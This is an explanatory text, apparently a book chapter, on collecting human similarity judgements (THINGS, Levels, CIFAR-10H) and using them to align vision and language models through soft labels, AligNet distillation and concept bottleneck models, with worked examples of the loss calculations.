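Concept annotations record the properties that someone would mention in explaining an answer, such as whether a scan shows fluid around the lungs. Each property is named, so another expert can check and correct the annotations. But someone has to list the properties first, and anything missing from the list isn't recorded. People may also interpret the wording differently. For example, two doctors may use different thresholds for "enlarged". Kriegeskorte and Mur prefer similarity judgements because people choose and weigh the properties themselves, but researchers then have to infer which properties people used.

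### Context and wording

Tversky found that similarity depends on the surrounding items, which affects the choice of task. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the third material was paper, but not when it was tin. *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* points out that where people place an item in an arrangement also depends on what else is on the screen.

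One remedy is to show each pair with many different third items and average the results. Another is to fix the context, as Born and colleagues did with data from an experiment in which people saw nine images and picked the two most like the one in the centre. They turned each screen into six triplets, all with the central image as context. In pairwise rating, people see no third item, so they supply their own context, which researchers cannot see.

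People's judgements of how objects are related can depend on the question they are asked. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, asked 695 students about triplets drawn from the same 190 objects. Some students chose the two objects that looked most alike, some the two that were most alike in concept or use, and some the two that they would most likely find together. The instructions for the third question used the example of a parrot, a chick and a tractor, and gave the chick and the tractor as the correct answer because both belong on a farm. Half of the groups saw pictures and half saw words, but the two versions of each question produced similar results, so the question mattered more than the format. A hospital that wants to know which scans call for similar treatment should therefore ask radiologists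 that question directly, because radiologists asked only for the odd one out might go by appearance.

### The THINGS collection

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest sets of similarity judgements. It contains 4.70 million odd-one-out answers about photographs of 1,854 objects, from 12,340 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. They were told to focus on the object but not what should make it odd. A typical answer took 2.8 seconds, and participants earned $0.10 for every 20 answers.

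There are 1.06 billion possible triplets of these objects, so the collection covers less than half of one percent of them. But every pair of objects appeared together at least once, and about eight times on average. To get from these answers to a measure of similarity, the researchers gave each object a list of numbers and computed a similarity s for every pair. The model's probability that objects i and j are the most alike of three is

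e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk))

If lizard and snake have a similarity of 3 and each has a similarity of 1 to the fern, people have a 79% probability of picking the fern as the odd one out. Training adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices more probable.

An earlier version with 1.46 million answers already predicted new choices as well as the full collection does. That fits the formula above, which gives about 1.3 million for 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions. The extra answers mainly added detail, raising the number of dimensions from 49 to 66. For example, "dessert" replaced a general dimension for food. One of the researchers named the dimensions by looking at them. If the list of dimensions had existed beforehand, annotating every object on every dimension would have taken only about 122,000 answers, but the list was derived from the triplets.

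### The Levels dataset

THINGS triplets are random, so most contain three quite different objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues' Levels dataset, which showed that image models are weak on broad categories, tests three kinds of judgement separately. Broad triplets contain images from three different categories. Fine triplets contain three images from one category, such as three dogs. Boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another. The images come from ImageNet, which has a great many dogs and birds, so the researchers grouped its categories into 717 wider ones and sampled evenly from those.

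Each participant answered 330 questions in about 45 minutes and was paid £8.47 including a bonus, or about 2.6 pence per answer, several times the THINGS rate. Five people saw each triplet, so the researchers could measure disagreement directly.

They also recorded how long each answer took, on the assumption that people take longer when they are unsure. *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the data, supports this assumption. People answered fastest and agreed most on boundary triplets, and were slower and more divided on broad and fine ones. Response times add information because five answers can split in only a few ways, whereas time varies continuously. But people can also be slow because they are distracted, and the researchers left out answers that took more than 10 seconds.

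### The noise ceiling

No model can match everyone when people disagree. If answers to a triplet split 70/20/10, a model that always gives the most common answer matches 70% of single answers, and no other strategy does better. A model that reproduced the split, giving the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, would match only

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

or 54%, which is also how often two randomly chosen people would agree.

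The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any model can reach on a whole dataset. If the most common answers to three triplets have shares of 100%, 70% and 40%, the ceiling is their average, 70%. Hebart and colleagues estimated the ceiling for THINGS by putting sets of 1,000 triplets to between 25 and 40 people each and averaging the share of the most common answer, which gave about 68%. Their model correctly predicted 64% of choices, almost nine-tenths of the way from guessing (33%) to the ceiling.

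This method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because it uses whichever answer happened to be most common in the sample. With only five answers per triplet, the error could be large. If everyone chose at random, the most common of five answers would have an average share of 56%, although the true ceiling would be 33%.

For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues avoided this by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the other four. If the answers split 4–1, the four people in the majority match the others and the fifth does not, so the score is 80%. If they split 3–2, the other four answers are tied 2–2 for each of the three people in the majority, and are 3–1 against each of the two in the minority. With ties broken at random, the expected score is 30%, even though 60% of people gave the most common answer. Averaging over all triplets gave the human scores of 62% on broad triplets,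 89% on boundaries and 66% on fine triplets.

A model can exceed these figures because the researchers score it against the majority answer, so a model that always chose that answer would score 100%. Some retrained models score above 62% on broad triplets.

### Training on disagreement

A soft label changes what a classifier learns. In place of the usual −log q(y), the loss becomes

loss = −Σ p(c) · log q(c)

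where p(c) is the share of people who chose label c, q(c) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all labels. For the photograph with seven votes for "lizard" and three for "snake", this is −0.7 · log q(lizard) − 0.3 · log q(snake). The table shows the loss for three possible models.

| q(lizard) | q(snake) | q(fern) | Loss with the label "lizard" | Loss with the 70/30 soft label |
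| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.63 |

With the ordinary label, the first model has the lowest loss because it is almost certain of that label, and the other two have the same loss. With the soft label, the second model has the lowest loss because its uncertainty is similar to people's, and the third has a higher loss because it confuses a lizard with a fern. The lowest possible loss with the soft label is 0.61, which a model reaches when its probabilities exactly match the split in people's judgements.

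Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of this idea in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 labels for 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". The new dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 labels per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about them more often than about sharp photographs. Participants earned $1.50 for labelling 200 images, so the full set of labels for each image cost about 38 cents.

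Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier, once with ordinary labels and once with soft ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of much less similar images, where "horse", for example, included zebras. The soft labels changed confidence more than accuracy, making classifiers much less confident when wrong but only slightly less confident when right. The researchers also compared other ways of softening labels and concluded that the labels' match with human uncertainty mattered, not just their softness.

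Both versions of each classifier were trained on the same images, so the comparison shows the effect of adding labels to a fixed set, not whether 51 labels for one image are more useful than one label each for 51 images. Soft labels therefore make most sense where new images are scarce, or where a project has already collected several opinions on each case.

THINGS has too few repeated triplets for this kind of vote counting, so Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) estimated the splits with a method from *VICE* (2022). VICE gives each object an average position and a spread on each dimension of the space, rather than the fixed position used in ordinary models of odd-one-out answers. The researchers drew 50 sets of positions from these distributions, calculated the probability of each of the three answers under each set, and averaged the results. Even a triplet that only one person had answered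 could then have a soft label such as 60/30/10. A model trained on these estimates predicted human uncertainty better than one trained with an earlier method that used the single answers.

These estimates, however, pool answers from many people, which *VICE* notes makes sense if they all share the same mental representation. If some people consistently group objects by use and others by appearance, the method will represent their disagreement as one person's uncertainty.

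### How collections go wrong

Careless raters are the easiest problem to spot. The THINGS researchers looked for people who answered too fast, repeated the same response pattern too often or gave more than three different ages, and they discarded 15% of all answers. Other projects include questions with obvious answers. For Levels, participants had to get at least 90% of 16 such questions right, and someone clicking at random would pass less than once in a million attempts. Kim and colleagues removed only people who got more than three of five wrong. A random clicker would pass that test 54% of the time, so some careless answers probably remain in their data. But a strict test may exclude attentive people who see an "obvious" question differently.

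Lay raters judging expert material are harder to detect, because they may agree with each other. If members of the public compared chest X-rays, they might all pick out the darkest image, which would produce a high noise ceiling but no information about disease. Giving radiologists some of the same triplets is a useful check. If each group agrees internally but the two groups disagree, the public is judging something different from what the radiologists are judging. Expert ratings also need checks, but these can be small. For another part of their project, Hebart and colleagues had two raters separate signal from noise in brain scans and rate their confidence in each label from 1 to 3. Both raters labelled 807 of the same items, and they agreed 87% of the time on whether an item was signal.

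Too few repeats can make chance look like agreement. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* collected four answers to each two-way choice and counted people as consistent if at least three answers matched, which happened in 83% of cases. Coin flips would meet this threshold 62.5% of the time. The unanimous answers are stronger evidence of consistency, because they made up 47% of cases, compared with 12.5% for coin flips.

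If each person answers only once, even many answers cannot show why people disagree. A 6–4 split could come from ten people who are all unsure, or from six who firmly hold one view and four who firmly hold another. Asking the same people again separates the two cases. When Hebart and colleagues did this, the noise ceiling was 86% within a person and 68% between people. The repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets after the originals, so some participants may have remembered their first answers. Still, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement in THINGS reflects lasting differences between people, which averaging removes.

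If all participants come from one culture, the data may not show it. The objects in THINGS come from American English, participants in Levels had to be fluent in English, and the students in Kim and colleagues' study all attended one Australian university. Recruiting more people from the same population makes the average more precise but no more representative, and the noise ceiling cannot reveal the problem because it measures agreement only among those who took part. Researchers can look for cultural differences only if they record who answered and ask people elsewhere the same questions. They then have to decide whose judgements a model should follow.

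## Training a model on human similarity judgements

Human similarity judgements cover few images compared with the data used to train modern vision models. The THINGS dataset contains millions of judgements, but they concern only 1,854 photographs. Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model fine-tuned (trained further) on so few images soon fits those particular images and loses many of its earlier abilities. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two models with a range of settings, the tuned model was almost always worse than the original at learning ImageNet categories from one example each.

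Their alternative, AligNet, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. It uses the human answers to adjust one model, the teacher, which then answers millions of similar questions about a much wider range of images. Other models, the students, learn from the teacher's answers. This training moved ViT-B's representations of lizards closer to those of other animals.

### How AligNet works

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with their captions, which represents each image as a list x of 1,152 numbers. The researchers left the model itself unchanged and learned only a linear transformation of its output,

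x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Such a transformation can stretch the space along directions that matter to people and shrink it along others. The researchers chose W and b so that the similarities between transformed images would reproduce the soft labels that VICE had estimated from THINGS.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) had found that naively fitting human judgements in this way changed which images lay close together and made the representations less useful for other tasks. AligNet therefore adds a penalty that grows as W departs from a uniform scaling of the space, which would leave every image with the same neighbours. With this penalty, the transformation still raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44% to 62%, against an estimated noise ceiling of 67%.

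Next, the researchers ran the teacher on the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet and used the results to group similar images into clusters. They made 10 million new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Students trained on random triplets were substantially worse at learning new categories from one example, but choosing triplets using ImageNet's own labels worked just as well as using the clusters.

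The teacher then gives each triplet a soft label. It computes the similarity s of each pair and converts the three similarities into probabilities p as the THINGS model does, dividing e^s for each pair by the sum of e^s over all three pairs.

Suppose the images show a lizard, a snake and a fern, with similarities of 2.0 for lizard and snake, 1.0 for lizard and fern, and 0.5 for snake and fern. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The teacher's most likely answer is that the fern is the odd one out, but the probability of that answer is only 63%.

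A student sees the same three images and produces its own probabilities, q, in the same way, except that the researchers first divide its similarities by 100, a setting they found by trial. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

loss = Σ p · log(p / q)

The sum runs over the three pairs. This is the soft-label loss described earlier minus the lowest value that loss can take, so a perfect match scores zero. For the lizard, snake and fern, three possible students would have these losses:

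| Student's probabilities | What the student has learned | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | The teacher's judgement, including its doubt | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Nothing about these images | 0.19 |
| 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 | To group the lizard with the fern | 0.40 |

Training adjusts all of the student's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over many triplets. A second penalty increases as these numbers move further from their starting values, so that the student retains what it has already learned.

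### How much closer the models came to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned seven student models that had learned from different data in different ways. Three were ordinary image classifiers of increasing size (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). CapPa had learned to write captions, a small version of SigLIP had learned to match images with captions, and the two DINO models had learned to represent images without labels. The table shows how often each model agreed with people's majority choice on the Levels triplets, before and after tuning.

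| Model | Broad categories | Fine distinctions | Category boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 40% → 67% | 51% → 59% | 92% → 94% |
| ViT-B | 36% → 68% | 46% → 60% | 89% → 94% |
| ViT-L | 35% → 69% | 41% → 60% | 94% → 94% |
| CapPa | 43% → 66% | 49% → 60% | 70% → 93% |
| DINOv1 | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| DINOv2 | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
| SigLIP | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
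| One person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

The models improved most on broad categories, where every model finished above the rate at which one person agrees with the majority of the others. They improved less on fine distinctions, and DINOv1 did not improve on these, though it had begun only three points below the human rate. The researchers were surprised by the gains on fine distinctions, because THINGS has only one photograph per object, so nobody had been asked to compare three dogs. They suggest that the student models combined people's broad groupings with the teacher model's own representation of close relations.

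Other tests showed a similar pattern. On data from a study that asked people to arrange pictures on a screen, tuning raised the correlation between ViT-B's similarities and people's from 0.06 to 0.75. On pairwise ratings within single categories, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.47 before tuning and from 0.45 to 0.52 after. Most of that gain came from animals and cars, and tuning made little difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS contains too few objects of those kinds.

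The students also became more alike. On the arrangement task, their correlations started between 0.04 and 0.49 and all finished at 0.74 or 0.75. This is partly to be expected, since they all learned from the same teacher.

The soft labels were meant to teach uncertainty as well as answers, so the researchers checked whether a model was less certain about the triplets that people took longer to judge. They measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the three answers. On broad triplets, the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 after, although the paper's supplement describes the tuned figure as close to 0.4. Response time is itself a rough measure of people's uncertainty, as it correlated at only 0.33 with disagreement among the people who judged the same broad triplets.

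### Effects on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether tuning a model to agree better with people about odd ones out also makes it more useful. They gave a simple classifier each model's representations and one labelled image per category, then tested it on new images. The test covered four models and ten image collections, including birds, flowers, pets and scenes. Tuning improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. The largest gain they mention was on pets, where DINOv2's accuracy rose by a factor of 2.7.

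Tuning also helped when the test images differed systematically from the training images. In one set of four benchmarks, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Every model improved on all four, as one would hope if dogs of all breeds now lay closer together in the models' representations. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that most models misclassify but people do not, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5.

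The gains were smaller for blurry or noisy images (1.8 points on average) and for drawings and sculptures (1.4 points), and SigLIP became slightly worse at both. The researchers say the method gives models clearer concepts but does not help with corrupted or stylised pictures. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, still improved in most tests with few examples, but tuning had almost no effect on its robustness results or made them worse. This kind of alignment thus seems to add less to a better starting model. Among the ordinary classifiers, however, larger models gained more. With ten examples per category, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the smallest, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest.

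Copying a strong teacher can improve a student model even if the teacher was not trained on human judgements. To test how much the human answers contributed, the researchers repeated the procedure without the first step, so the teacher was not trained on any human answers. These control students agreed with people on 49% to 59% of broad triplets, compared with 66% to 69% for AligNet. The human answers therefore account for much of the improvement in agreement.

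The human judgements account for much less of the improvement in learning from one example. AligNet beat the control in 80 of 110 comparisons, and its advantage was statistically reliable but usually small. The researchers attribute the gain over the original models largely to the teacher and the training method.

The control moved images from the same category further apart, perhaps because it gave weight to features such as colour or style. The researchers asked 49 people about the 200 pairs of same-category images on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Every participant agreed more with the AligNet version.

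Learning broad human-like structure also does not replace ordinary training. A network trained only on AligNet's triplets came close to the tuned models on THINGS and on some tests of the dog-breed kind. But with one example per ImageNet category, it reached about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

### Whether more alignment is always better

Several of these models started with little alignment and finished with a lot. What happens in between is less clear. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that models with medium alignment should be the worst at few-shot learning (learning a category from a handful of examples).

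The argument treats teaching as communication. Alice wants to tell Bob where a new object belongs, but she can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the snake or to the fern?" Bob interprets her answers using his own representation. Let ε be the share of such questions on which their representations disagree. Each answer then carries

C = 1 + ε · log₂(ε) + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, so Bob needs about 1/C answers for each bit. If they disagree on 10% of questions, C is 0.53 and Bob needs about two answers per bit. If they disagree on 40%, C is 0.03 and he needs 34. At 50%, Alice's answers tell him nothing. But at 90% he needs only two again, because he can learn to reverse whatever she says. Plotted against alignment, performance therefore forms a U.

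To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They gave simple classifiers between 1 and 80 examples of each category in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The most aligned models learned best, and the least aligned seemed to do better than those in the middle. Tests on unusual images gave the same order. The table shows average accuracy for three groups of five models. Alignment is measured as the correlation between a model's similarities and people's.

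| Test images | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs that fool most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and statues | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Two other measures of alignment gave the same order, mostly with smaller gaps. Across all 491 models, with ImageNet accuracy adjusted for, distance from average alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well they learned from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged.

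The experiment does not quite match the theory. In the theory, performance is lowest when a model agrees with people no more often than chance, and a model below that level can do well only by disagreeing with them systematically. The experiment instead measured distance from the average model, whose agreement with people need not be at chance. Models from the same family also clustered together. All the BEiT models, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the left arm of the U may partly reflect something else those models have in common.

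AligNet compares the same models before and after training, so it is better evidence of what happens when someone changes a given model. ViT-B and ViT-L started among the least aligned models and improved a great deal. But AligNet took them to high alignment, so it does not rule out a dip in performance at intermediate levels. Because of that possibility, Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that a project that cannot collect enough human data to reach high alignment might do better to avoid alignment altogether.

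They also point out that human representations may be the wrong target for some problems. People have no useful intuitions about how proteins fold, so a model of protein folding should match the physics instead.

### Which tasks alignment harms

The effects of alignment also depend on which judgements people gave. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. The images in a triplet show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People saw a reference image and chose which of two variations looked more like it. The set includes only triplets on which six to ten people all agreed.

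The researchers fine-tuned several models on these choices with the loss

loss = max(0, 0.05 − d)

where d is how much closer the chosen image lies to the reference than the rejected one does. Once the chosen image is closer by 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Unlike AligNet's loss, this one contains no doubt, which makes sense for triplets on which everyone agreed.

Tuning improved counting in 35 of 36 comparisons. It also helped models mark out the objects in an image (16 of 20 comparisons) and estimate how far away things are (27 of 36), but it made them worse at classifying natural photographs. The researchers think counting may have improved because the images in many of the triplets differ in the number of objects. Tuning on such triplets may lead a model to give more weight to the number of birds in an image and less to the kind of bird, which would also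 explain the worse classification.

The result contrasts with AligNet, which mostly improved classification. In THINGS, people compare different kinds of object, so their answers are largely about categories, whereas NIGHTS holds the category roughly constant. The two projects also used different training methods and amounts of data, so the judgements may not fully explain the contrast. Still, *Beginning with You* (2025), which used NIGHTS at the start of training instead of at the end, also suggests that the choice of judgements affects what improves. It reports the largest improvements on benchmarks whose objects overlap with those in the triplets.

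Results are more encouraging for specialised images, as Sundaram and colleagues found that performance mostly held up on medical images. They also used the tuned models to choose examples for OpenFlamingo, a model that can answer questions about images. Before OpenFlamingo answered a question about a new image, they gave it the three labelled images that the tuned model found most similar. Its accuracy improved across many kinds of image, including medical ones.

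Researchers who model the brain train "encoders" to predict from an image how each small region of a person's visual cortex will respond. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) reports that fine-tuning encoders on similarity judgements made them agree better with human judgements but predict brain activity less accurately. For encoders personalised to one participant, agreement rose by an average of 190% in relative terms, and accuracy fell by 9.2%. For encoders tuned to the population as a whole, the gain was 119% and the loss 7.1%. The size of the loss varied substantially from person to person.

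Standard ways of improving models can also make them less aligned with human judgements. The 2022 study *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgements. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) instead examined how models judge the visible difference between a distorted image and the original. Agreement with people was lower for larger models, models that had seen each image more often in training, and models trained with stronger data augmentation and regularisation, two common techniques for improving performance on new images.

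The kind of alignment to aim for depends on the purpose. If people need to understand what a model has learned, alignment on broad categories seems to matter most. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared vision models on THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS, and found that models whose broad groupings matched people's were easier to interpret. Agreement on fine visual detail was not linked to interpretability.

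### Fewer labels, or a different context

AligNet starts from millions of human answers. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) describes networks that reached high alignment without training on any. Mehta and Bonner took a network's representations of the ImageNet images and found the direction along which these varied most. Splitting the images at the midpoint of that direction gives two classes, each with about half the images. Splitting them again along the next two directions gives eight. They then trained networks from scratch to sort images into these few classes, each of which mixes hundreds of visually different things.

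Networks trained on just eight classes matched human similarity judgements much better than otherwise identical networks trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000. The best of the coarsely trained networks also did better than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which are widely used and were trained on far more images. The content of the classes also matters, because when Mehta and Bonner split the images by raw pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness, the resulting networks resembled brain activity less than an untrained network did.

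The method depends indirectly on human knowledge. CLIP, which supplied some of the classes, had learned from captions that people wrote. But broad categories from WordNet and a few hand-made distinctions led to similar results, so the breadth of the classes seems to matter most.

Training a network on only eight classes does little to teach it to distinguish a terrier from a spaniel. Testing on THINGS would barely reveal this weakness because its triplets are mostly broad. The study measured agreement as a correlation over a whole table of similarities, while AligNet's main results are percentages of correct answers, so the published figures can't be used to tell which method brings a model closer to people. The results of coarse training still support AligNet's claim that ordinary labels teach models too little about broad categories.

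Both methods produce one fixed space, whatever the context. Born and colleagues let the context change the calculation and leave each image where it is. Their similarity between images i and j in context c is

s = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two representations, each scaled to length 1, and A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context image. If A_c leaves everything unchanged, the result is the ordinary sum of products. Training penalises departures from that default, so context changes the answer only where the human data call for it.

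The earlier example of the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart shows how this works with invented numbers. On the dimensions "animal" and "vehicle", the dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer multiplies the "animal" products by 1.5 and the "vehicle" products by 0.5, the cart's similarity becomes 0.9 to the dog and 0.4 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out.

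Born and colleagues tested three original models and their AligNet versions, and context improved the predictions of all six. Part of the improvement over the untouched models came from refitting the space to the new data, but the context weights added more in every case. AligNet and context weighting therefore make different improvements, and a system can use both. However, context weighting needs the context as an input. In the experiment, the context was a picture on the screen. For a radiologist, it might be the patient's history or the referring doctor's question, which the method does not yet handle.

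### Language models and the newest scores

Chatbots learn from human writing, which ought to convey how people group things. Studdiford and colleagues tested which features of a language model are associated with human-like concepts. They asked 77 freely downloadable models 35,000 questions each, such as which of two objects is more similar to a third, and used each model's answers to build a space. They then rotated and rescaled each space to fit the one derived from people's THINGS answers, and measured how much of the human layout it explained.

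Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good replies, was the strongest predictor of alignment. Models with larger internal representations were also better aligned. Total model size correlated with alignment, but not after the researchers accounted for the other features. Models trained on images as well as text were no better aligned, and after the same adjustment they were slightly less aligned, although the sample contained few such models. Results were broadly similar for 213 emotion words.

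These are correlations between existing models. Another possible explanation for the role of instruction tuning is that models without it have human-like concepts but are bad at answering questions in the required form. Alignment correlated at 0.68 with a test of how well models follow instructions. General ability does not ensure alignment, since GPT-5.4 scores about 91% on a demanding reasoning benchmark but had less human-like concepts on this measure than some open models that do much worse on that benchmark.

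Models that handle both images and text show a similar gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the Levels triplets to two of Google's general-purpose models. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the majority on 55% of broad triplets, 59% of fine ones and 89% of boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61%, 61% and 90%. It did about as well as an individual person on broad triplets and boundaries, but worse than the much smaller AligNet models on broad triplets. The instructions told the models to answer before giving any explanation, which may have lowered their scores.

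*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from China, on 453,642 THINGS triplets. The largest model's answers matched people's 37% of the time when it answered immediately, barely better than guessing, and 55% of the time when it reasoned first.

The researchers also tried to teach the models people's reasons for their choices. They used the 66 dimensions, such as "metallic", that Hebart and colleagues had derived from the THINGS answers. For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of the human choice. They presumed that the reason for the choice was the dimension whose removal changed this probability most. A language model then wrote a short explanation based on that dimension, and the researchers trained Qwen3-VL to produce the explanation followed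 by the answer. To preserve its other skills, they mixed 80,000 of these examples with 228,000 ordinary image tasks.

The table shows agreement with people on THINGS, where the ceiling is about 69%. It also shows the change in percentage points on two general benchmarks. MMMU tests university-level subjects, and MMBench tests a wide range of visual skills.

| Qwen3-VL size | Answers at once | Reasons first | After training | Change on MMMU | Change on MMBench |
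| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 41% | 53% | 57% | +3.12 | −1.57 |
| 8 billion | 40% | 52% | 57% | +3.55 | −0.05 |
| 30 billion | 37% | 55% | 56% | +4.34 | −3.58 |

Training helped all three models, but the gain over plain reasoning shrank to less than one point for the largest. E and colleagues call the loss on MMBench slight, which is accurate for the two smaller models but understates the loss for the largest. The ordinary tasks in the training mix may have contributed to the gains on MMMU. Two other recent models began at about the same level. Gemma 3 rose from 56% to 57%, and Qwen2.5-VL from 57% to 59%. These results are a little below those of most AligNet students, which reached 59% to 63% on THINGS.

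Naming the presumed reason in the instructions, without any training, lowered the smallest model's agreement from 53% to 49%. The researchers conclude that a model has to learn to use these dimensions and that telling it about them is not enough. Another possible explanation is that the presumed reasons are often wrong. They come from an average over thousands of people, each reduces what may have been several considerations to one dimension, and nobody asked the participants to explain their choices.

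## Building named human concepts into a model

E and colleagues inferred people's reasons from their choices. Another approach is to ask for the reasons first. Experts list the concepts they would use to explain an answer, annotators mark which concepts apply to each training example, and engineers build a model, called a concept bottleneck model, that can reach its answer only through those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had tried it earlier for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks became more accurate.

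### From image to concepts to answer

The model has two parts. The first takes an image and outputs a value for each concept. The second takes only those values and outputs the answer, so the image can affect the answer only through the concept values.

Take an invented model that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant from two concepts, "irregular border" and "several colours". Its second part computes

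score = 2.0 × irregular border + 1.5 × several colours − 2.0

and converts the score into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). For one photograph, the first part outputs 0.2 for the border and 0.9 for the colours. The score is 0.40 + 1.35 − 2.0 = −0.25, which gives a probability of 0.44. A clinician looks at the photograph, sees that the border is plainly irregular, and changes the 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 1.35 and the probability to 0.79.

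This kind of correction is called an intervention. The clinician can also use it to test how much a prediction depends on a concept. Setting "several colours" to 0 in the original prediction lowers the probability to 0.17, so the original probability depended mostly on the colours. The edit changes only a number in the model, so it shows how the model uses a concept, not what causes cancer.

Researchers can also search an ordinary network for concepts after training by fitting a simple classifier, or probe, to its internal numbers. When Koh and colleagues tried this on bird photographs, the probes got 9% of the birds' attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a good probe would not show how to edit the network to change one concept without changing anything else.

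### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, the second part learns from the annotators' concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions, so it can adapt to that part's mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn at once from the loss

loss = answer loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Suppose that the lesion above is malignant and has both features. With the −log q loss used for ordinary labels, the answer loss is 0.83 and the two concept losses add up to 1.71, nearly all of it from the border. With λ at 1 the total is 2.54, and training has a strong incentive to get the border right. With λ at 0.01 the total is 0.84, and the mistake about the border hardly counts. At zero the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not mean anything.

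The researchers tested these methods on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The models graded arthritis in the X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten findings such as bone spurs. They classified the birds into 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
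| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions on the X-rays worse, perhaps because radiologists assign the grade from these same findings. The sequential model also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the X-rays. On birds, every bottleneck model did worse than the ordinary network.

Concepts can also make a model less reliant on backgrounds, which misled the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network then misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. An attribute such as black wings occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting the attribute than for predicting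 the species.

### What a correction changes

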